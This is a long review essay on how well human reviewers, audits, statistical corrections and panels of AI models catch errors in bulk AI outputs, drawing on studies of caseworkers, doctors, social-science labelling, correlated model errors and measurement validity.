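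The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed a poor chatbot about as often as a good one.

The suggestions still helped on average, raising accuracy from 49% to 70%. But caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored only 76%, so they would have done much better by accepting every suggestion. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Even so, it suggests that an organisation that requires a human decision on each item could end up with more mistakes than the model made, which is a problem for supporters of per-item review.

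Drafting replies to patients is closer to everyday bulk use. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

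Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model that reads images. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. In 477 readings, pathologists who had been wrong without the model were right with it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied a chatbot's assessments, though this doesn't prove that they would have noticed a mistake.

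The difference may be partly due to how easily people could check the output. The pathologists had the tissue images in front of them, while the caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. This would fit a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer comparing a one-page summary with a one-page letter is in a fairly good position to catch errors, unlike one who would have to read a 60-page transcript.

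### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Many laws and policies allow a public body to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can make things worse. He first argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often trust a system more when its advice comes with an explanation, even if the advice is wrong.

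Green also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have rejected. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion and did not let the score determine the sentence. Green replies that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about accuracy and bias still apply.

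Oversight rules also direct blame at the most junior person involved. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work. Green argues that the chief and the software companies were more responsible because they chose to use an unreliable system.

Green proposes a two-stage approval process for high-stakes government tools. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that it suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works. It would then have to publish that justification and get approval through a public review before using the tool. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion, mostly or entirely by itself. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

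Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge cannot verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A caseworker can compare a summary with its source, so reviewers of generated text should have a better chance of catching errors. The newer experiments weaken that argument, because the programmers missed most of the hidden faults even though they could have tested their code. Green's argument about blame would hold even if reviewers caught every mistake, but a government could address it by making agency heads answerable for a tool while keeping human review.

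Colorado has tried something like the first stage of Green's proposal. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026) worked with the state's labour department on a tool that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. Staff rated the tool highly, and its questions were better than those in past cases. But in a randomised trial, staff who used it worked no faster and no better than staff without it. An agency that had relied on staff opinions and old records would probably have adopted the tool. The trial tested whether the tool was useful, so an agency following Green's proposal would also need to measure how often staff caught its mistakes.

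### Ways to improve review

Supporters of per-item review can fairly reply that many of these experiments tested people under poor conditions. Reviewers might catch more errors if they had links to sources, made their own judgement before seeing the output, were tested with planted errors or had limited caseloads.

Links to sources should make checking quicker. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such links with 46 doctors, who answered questions about skin conditions and could change their answers after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't.

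The links also seem to have made wrong answers more convincing. When a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it. But a reviewer who clicks a link and finds a relevant-looking page can easily stop checking.

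The second change is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance on AI, and Green also considers it promising. In Chanda and colleagues' study, though, the doctors wrote down their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

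Judging first also removes most of the time saved by using AI, because the reviewer does the whole job before looking at the output. It therefore suits a small number of important decisions better than a batch of a million. An organisation could use it on a random sample, but that would be an audit rather than per-item review.

A supervisor can make errors less rare by mixing outputs with known mistakes into the pile. The supervisor tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and corrects the planted outputs before anyone uses them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Feedback may have helped the programmers too. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they went from fixing 28% of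 the hidden faults to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of that improvement could have come from practice.

Planting errors is also a way to measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 35 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 35%, give or take nine percentage points. If they also find 175 real errors, the batch probably contained about 500, and about 325 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Invented names, for example, are easy to plant and easy to find, so a test that used only those would overstate the catch rate.

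The obvious remedy for reviewers' lack of time is to limit their caseload. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* summarises advice from the legal writer Jerry Lawson, who says reviewers need a manageable volume and the authority to stop the process without being punished for the delay. At five minutes per check, a reviewer with six hours a day for the work can handle about 70 outputs.

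The experiments offer some indirect support for giving reviewers more time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' data, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But fixing a fault takes time, so these figures don't prove that an extra five minutes would have helped the programmers who missed one. An organisation could test this directly by planting errors, giving some reviewers fewer cases than others, and comparing their catch rates.

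### A disagreement between federal officials

These improvements need staff, which some public bodies are losing. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the people or contract support to do it. He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

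Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if an agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. He said the agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and the agency should monitor them continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He supports keeping humans in the loop and says AI is a real threat to security. He compared using the technology to giving a gun to a child, because the adult is still responsible for what happens.

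Both men were talking mainly about security, where Rojas's conditions make more sense than in casework. Restricting an agent's access can stop it from deleting a database but not from leaving an important fact out of a summary. An agency that dropped human review of casework under those conditions would still need another way to find out how often the output was wrong.

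## Do audit samples find the errors that matter?

An agency that no longer reads every output can still audit a random sample to estimate how often its model is wrong. But people who run a model in bulk usually have more specific questions, such as whether two groups really differ or whether any output could seriously hurt somebody. A good overall accuracy score can be misleading on both questions.

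### A false difference from an accurate model

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 online comments, half from older users and half from younger ones, and uses a model to label the hostile ones. In each group, 20% of the comments are hostile, and the model misses 10% of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments by older users and 10% of those by younger users, perhaps because it misclassifies some slang as abuse.

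| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Really hostile | 20% | 20% |
| Hostile and flagged | 18% | 18% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4% | 8% |
| Total flagged as hostile | 22% | 26% |
| Labels that are correct | 94% | 90% |

The model is 92% accurate overall, yet the researcher would report that younger users are more hostile, by 26% to 22%. With this many comments, the margin of error on the gap is only about half a point, so the result is highly significant. But it is false, and collecting more comments would make it look more certain without correcting it.

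A random audit of 500 comments would find about 40 mistakes and confirm the 92% accuracy. If the auditors thought to split the sample by age, they would find about 15 mistakes among the older users' comments and 25 among the younger users'. A difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model were equally accurate on both groups, so the auditors could easily dismiss it.

Labels with random errors can distort a result less than more accurate labels whose errors are skewed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug increased bad reactions, with a true effect of 1.0 on their scale. When 15% of the labels were wrong at random, the estimated effect was 0.62. A labeller that was 93.6% accurate, but missed far more reactions among patients on the drug than among the others, gave an estimate of 0.37. One that was 93.8%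 accurate and made the opposite mistake gave 1.43.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed two published studies with eight models. One was a trial of reading lessons, which had estimated a benefit of 0.44 using human scores of pupils' essays. The estimates based on the models' scores all showed a benefit, but they ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned officials more often in good economic news than in bad. With two of the eight models, the reanalysis gave the opposite result.

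*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows algebraically that a total can be exactly right when a comparison between groups is wrong. If a model overcounts by two points in one group and undercounts by two points in another of the same size, the errors cancel in the total but shift the gap between the groups by four points.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

In the largest test of this problem, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They used five to seven prompts per task and collected 13 million labels. One task was to judge whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing.

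They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. A hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels. They counted the result from the model labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or had the direction wrong.

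GPT-4o, the best model in the test, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, its conclusions were wrong 31% of the time. The other large models did about as well. The smallest models were wrong about half the time, hardly better than random labels, which were wrong 53% of the time.

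At those rates, if half of a researcher's 100 hypotheses were true, GPT-4o's labels would produce about 47 significant results, and about 15 of those would be false positives or in the wrong direction. Estimates of effect size were even less reliable. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

Higher accuracy helped, but not enough to make the conclusions reliable. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human annotators agreed closely.

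Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. Their regression explained only about 15% of the variation. Of the explained variation, the task accounted for 21% and accuracy for 8%, while giving examples in the prompt or describing the task in more detail accounted for about 0.1%. So these common ways of improving a prompt do little by themselves to prevent wrong conclusions.

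Prompt wording can still change an individual result. By picking from the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, or 70% using only the seven best models.

In the 31% figure, a conclusion counts as wrong even if the p-value (the usual measure of significance) only moves from 0.04 to 0.06, though those results are nearly the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, at almost 70%, but they stayed high far from it too, so borderline cases don't explain the whole problem. The researchers had also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the task easier for the models than it would be in practice.

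### Whether newer models do better

The 18 models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, all now at least a generation old. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat with 2026 models. Bigger models did better in the original study, so current ones probably would too, but the gains were already shrinking. Llama's rate of wrong conclusions was 37% for the model with 8 billion parameters and 32% for the much larger one with 70 billion.

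Smaller studies suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models, including several from 2026, on two questions where the right answer was "no effect". One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. Some prompts and settings still produced a false effect on recent models, though a shift of as little as three percentage points counted as an effect.

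Thomas and colleagues also found that about 73% of the setups that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next model released. They therefore suggest that researchers publish their full method in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) found across three datasets in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that the way researchers obtain the labels can still reverse the direction of a result. They recommend statistical correction with human labels, but note that it makes estimates less precise.

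### What the corrections cost

That loss of precision is the main complaint against corrections such as design-based supervised learning. Baumann and colleagues found that without a correction, false differences appeared in 30% to 38% of cases, even when they mixed human labels with the model's. Corrections lowered that rate to about the intended 5%, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

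Using only human labels worked surprisingly well. A random sample of 100 human labels showed a difference where none existed about 10% of the time, much less often than 100,000 uncorrected model labels did. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, the lowest average of any method in the study.

A sample of only 100 human labels rarely produces a significant result, true or false, so its success is less impressive than it sounds. The table shows this trade-off for the online comments. It gives the approximate chance of a significant result for the false gap above and for a real gap of four points (22% of older users' comments are hostile and 18% of younger users'). The model's error rates are the same as before.

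| Labels | Reports a gap when there is none | Finds the real four-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 model labels, uncorrected | Almost always | Almost never, and usually reverses it |
| 100 human labels alone | 5% | 7% |
| 500 human labels alone | 5% | 20% |
| 500 human labels plus correction | 5% | 36% |
| 1,500 human labels plus correction | 5% | 79% |

People who favour corrections reply that reporting uncertainty accurately means missing some real effects. If 500 human labels cannot settle whether a four-point gap exists, they argue, the researcher should say so, and the uncorrected figure only seems to settle it because it does not account for the model's biases. Baumann and colleagues largely accept this, and call the missed effects an inherent trade-off, not a failure of the method.

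This is a good reply to the complaint about missed effects, but it doesn't explain why human labels alone should do better than human labels plus a correction. In theory they shouldn't, because prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as human labels alone when it is set to rely on the model by the right amount. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) repeats this known guarantee.

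The one direct comparison of the two main corrections mostly supports the theory. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) tested them on four datasets and compared the results with a regression on expert labels for every text. On average, both corrections came closer to that regression than a small set of expert labels did. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but did worse than expert labels alone on a set of news articles labelled for misinformation, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

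Baumann and colleagues counted changes in statistical significance, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured the distance from the right answer. Some of Baumann's tests also used 100 or fewer human labels, where corrections are least reliable. These differences don't fully resolve the conflict, and a researcher with only 100 labels has little reason to expect much from a correction.

How much the model helps depends on how closely its labels follow human ones. For a simple average over a very large batch, the best possible correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of labels. With that correction, 500 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,140 would without it if *r* is 0.75, but only about 550 if *r* is 0.3. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a case where a model's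 preferences correlated only weakly with people's and the standard correction brought only a marginal improvement.

Researchers can calculate how many human labels they need before they start. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas that reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's labels carry no information. In the example, a study needs about 1,500 human labels with the correction, and about 3,100 without it, for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining the labels of several models before correcting them recovers much of the lost precision.

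### Rare and serious errors

Corrections can fix a comparison, but they can't reveal an error so rare that the sample doesn't contain it. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, such as a false warning of suicidal thoughts in someone's social-work record. A million outputs would include about 100 of these mistakes, but an audit of 300 outputs would have a 3% chance of finding even one.

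If one output in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, checkers would need to review about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the rule of three. If they notice only 60% of the serious mistakes in the outputs they review, they would need to review about 50,000. Finding one mistake shows only that the problem exists. Estimating its frequency to within about half of the true value, in either direction, would take roughly 150,000 checks, even if checkers noticed every serious mistake.

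A targeted search can find such errors with much less work. Suppose a keyword search picks out 20,000 summaries that mention suicide or self-harm, and these contain 80 of the 100 serious mistakes. One in 250 of them therefore has a serious mistake, so checking about 750 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The organisation could then fix the cause or have people read all 20,000.

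The other 20 mistakes are now even harder to find, because they are spread over 980,000 outputs. Reviewers would need to check nearly 150,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. A targeted search is therefore a good way to find serious errors that somebody has thought of, but it can't show that there are no others. If one unnoticed mistake could ruin someone's life, no affordable random sample can justify leaving the rest of the outputs unread.

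### Small groups

Errors can also be common in a small group without noticeably raising the overall rate. Suppose 1% of applicants wrote through an interpreter, and the model is wrong about 30% of them but only 5% of everybody else. The overall error rate is 5.25%. An audit of 500 applicants would include about five who used an interpreter and find one or two mistakes among them, too few to reveal a pattern.

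Auditors can solve this by sampling the group separately. They would need about 320 checks to measure a 30% error rate to within five points. But doing this for 20 groups would take about 6,400 checks. If auditors test all 20 at the usual 5% significance level, they should also expect about one to look worse than average by chance. They should confirm a bad result with a fresh sample before acting on it.

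Auditors can only sample groups that appear in the records. If nobody recorded which applicants used an interpreter, auditors can't draw a sample of them. They also may not think to check the relevant group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues about prestige shifted models' labels by 12 to 13 points. Few auditors would think to compare accuracy for prestigious and obscure companies.

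Design-based supervised learning helps somewhat here because it corrects a comparison even when nobody knows what caused the errors. But it only works for comparisons between recorded groups, and a group with five checked cases will have a margin of error too wide to be useful.

### Drift

An audit result also goes out of date. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that some model names ending in "latest" refer to versions that the supplier updates without notice. They also describe a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated labelling tasks with the same model over several months and found that the labels changed enough to affect which results were statistically significant.

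Repeating a run on the same day won't reveal this kind of change. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 three times on political advertisements, its accuracy scores were very consistent but fairly low, at 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They recommend open-weight models partly because an organisation can download one and keep the exact version it tested.

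Even if the model stays the same, the documents can change, so an organisation still needs new audits. Small audits are slow to detect a change. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, comparing 300 outputs from before the rise with 300 from after it will show a significant increase only about a third of the time. Combining each month's results improves the chance of detecting the rise, but the errors continue while the results accumulate.

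A script can detect a change in the model itself without any new human labels. Each month, it can run the same 1,000 old documents through the model and count how many answers differ from last month's. A sudden jump would be a reason to do a full audit at once. This check doesn't cover new kinds of document, which only a fresh sample can do.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but it is often wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and compared their own labels with those of 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

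On the seven clearer tasks, agreement among the three researchers averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the seven less clear tasks, the researchers' agreement was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. An auditor who treated one researcher's labels as the truth would have blamed the model for many differences that were disagreements about the rule.

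Rewriting the rules for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, raised the researchers' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labels to a good model's. But the three researchers had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Baumann's results also show that high agreement doesn't guarantee that a comparison will be correct.

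For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 24% of texts are clearly positive and another 10% could reasonably be labeled either way, the range is 24% to 34%. A wide range shows that the rule is too vague to support a precise figure, which a single percentage would hide.

Sometimes there is a right answer and the people checking miss it. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, a model marked 30% of texts positive, and 500 human labels corrected this to the true rate of 26%. If the people had overlooked a fifth of the positive texts, the corrected figure would have been about 21%, which is further from the true rate than the model's original 30%. The margin of error would not have reflected this mistake.

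In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) handle this by having an expert review a random part of the audit sample after ordinary coders have labeled it. They use the differences between the expert's labels and the coders' to correct the audit, then use the corrected audit to correct the model.

Suppose an expert reviews 100 of the 500 texts and finds five positives that the coders missed. That adds five points to the 21% and brings the estimate back to about 26%. The margin of error is about 4.8 points, compared with 6.1 if the researcher had used only the expert's 100 labels. In simulations and in tests based on Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams's full method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert labels alone.

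The expert can concentrate on texts where two coders disagreed, but must also review some where they agreed, because both can make the same mistake. Every text in the audit therefore needs a known chance of reaching the expert. The method also assumes that the expert is right, but even an expert who is more reliable than the coders can make mistakes.

### Labels that are true but not in the text

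A label can also be factually correct but wrong for the task. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often short news items state a person's occupation. If an item mentions a famous singer without saying what she does for a living, the right label is "cannot determine". A model that answers "entertainer" is wrong, even though she is one, because the item doesn't say so.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three current models with the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about ordinary lives and put either a famous name or an invented one in each. Some texts contradicted what the model would know about the famous person, such as by calling them a plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no information about the person's occupation, age or country.

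When the text contradicted the facts, none of the models answered from memory. When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age group or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not determine those details. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17% of the time, their age group 15% and their country 7%, but it never did this for the invented names.

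Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in this way, 354 were true of the famous person. An auditor who looked them up would have marked almost 99% of them correct, although the text supported none of them. Human checkers who recognise the name may make the same mistake. A random sample may also contain few texts that combine a famous name with missing information, so even a careful audit can miss the problem.

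When Wang and Song warned in the prompt that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, the rate of unsupported labels for occupations rose from 17% to 26%. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised it to 29%. An organisation that stresses accuracy to get better labels could therefore get more unsupported ones.

Memory can also affect judgements about people. Wang and Song gave the models notes on job applicants that contained almost nothing about their qualifications. Sharing a celebrity's name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating of an applicant's leadership by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but the increase was not statistically significant in the data the researchers had set aside to confirm their findings. The effects are small, but they favour applicants for something unrelated to merit.

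Two changes stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in occupations, ages and countries in these tests: adding a sentence that told the model the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and replacing the name with a placeholder. When the text did state the person's gender, the added sentence lowered the model's accuracy at identifying it from 86% to 78%. The placeholder raised that accuracy to 100%, but it won't work if the task depends on who the person is.

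The texts were short and artificial, and only one of the three models had the problem, so the rates may be quite different in real documents. An organisation can test its own run by processing a sample with and without names and looking at which labels change. It should also hide the names from the people who check those labels and tell them to judge only what the text supports.

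## Does agreement between models show that an answer is right?

Auditing requires human labels, and good ones are slow and expensive to collect. A second model costs very little, so one alternative is to run two models on every item and trust the answers on which they agree. This is less reliable the more often the two models make the same mistake.

### Two models and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions, or 810, and both are wrong on 1%, or 10. They agree on 820 questions and are wrong on 10 of those, or about 1.2%.

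Now suppose the models are just as accurate but are wrong together on 60 questions. Each makes another 40 mistakes of its own, so both are right on 860. They agree on 920 questions and are wrong on 60 of those, or about 6.5%. Relying on agreement reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.5%, compared with 1.2% for independent models.

The models also agree more often in the second case, on 92% of questions instead of 82%, so someone who trusted a high agreement rate would choose the worse pair.

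Agreement between two models should be stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are more than two possible answers, because the models can then both be wrong and still disagree. With four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would pick the same one a third of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by choosing at random. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would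 choose those too. But a second opinion is most needed on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

Models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company or were built on the same base. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even across companies. The two best models available may therefore share many of their errors.

Shared errors can also affect people who apply to several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but anyone whom one model wrongly rejected would have had less chance of an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

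### Effective votes

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The correlation is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. The formula comes from survey sampling, where you learn less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers. If each judge's error has variance *s*², the variance of the average of *k* judges is *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For *n* independent judges, it is *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

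With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 32/16.5, or about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise this above two, because the result never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Judges | Effective votes if *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 votes. Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number of votes to 1.9.

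Using more models did not help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran a panel of 32 models on three tasks of this kind and found that the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.7 votes at judging whether online comments were toxic.

Both studies deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and they counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority. Several models might choose a reasonable minority reading for the same good reason, which would look like a shared error. This can't fully explain the shared errors, because Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Li and colleagues also tried a measure that accounts for human disagreement. By that measure, the labels from all 32 models reflected the spread of human opinion about as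 well as labels from two to four randomly chosen people.

### When the vote loses to one of the voters

A panel of models can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

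The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average accuracy of about 75%. An organisation that did not know which model was best would therefore have gained from voting. But a few hundred labelled questions were enough to identify the best model, and using it alone would have been more accurate and much cheaper.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

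Some of the shared failures also came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received or on a court ruling issued after their training. Adding more models of the same kind would not have helped with those questions, because none of them would have had the information.

Voting works better in some other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed every member. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched the panel on one set of sentences and beat it on two others. Panel size and the number of effective votes don't determine whether voting will help, because a few weak members can outvote a strong one.

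Errors in forecasts seem to be even more closely correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three together worth about 1.2 independent votes. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

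The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share flaws. Two perfect forecasters would both give a 10% chance to an event with a 10% chance of happening. If it happened, both would be off by 90 points, and across many such events their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had made a mistake. The human figures also come from different questions. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

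### Repeatable scores that measure something else

Organisations often run the same model several times and report how closely the results match. This tests whether the procedure gives the same result each time (repeatability), but not whether it measures what people think it measures (validity). A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is repeatable, but weighing yourself again won't reveal the error.

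In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used a model to score written submissions to the European Commission's 2020 public consultation on regulating AI. The submissions came from 348 participants who also answered its survey. The model rated each submission's concern about safety, rights and the explainability of AI from 0 to 5. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99, but the scores barely matched the same participants' survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

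One reason is that the model judged whether the text talked about safety risks, while survey participants reported how concerned they were. Nearly everyone who raised safety in a submission expressed concern about it, so the model's score was a weak indicator of how strongly they felt.

The mismatch also varied by group. Business associations emphasised these concerns much more in their submissions than in their survey answers, by about one point on a standardised scale, while public authorities emphasised them less, by 0.7 points. Someone comparing how worried the groups were would therefore have reached a different answer with the model's scores than with the survey.

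Batzdorfer and Santagiustina stress that the survey isn't ground truth either, since people also adjust what they say in surveys. The model may have measured the emphasis in the submissions quite accurately, but the low correlations show that its scores can't replace survey answers. Repeating the run would never have revealed this. A second model with the same prompt would probably have agreed with the first, because it would have been answering the same wrong question.

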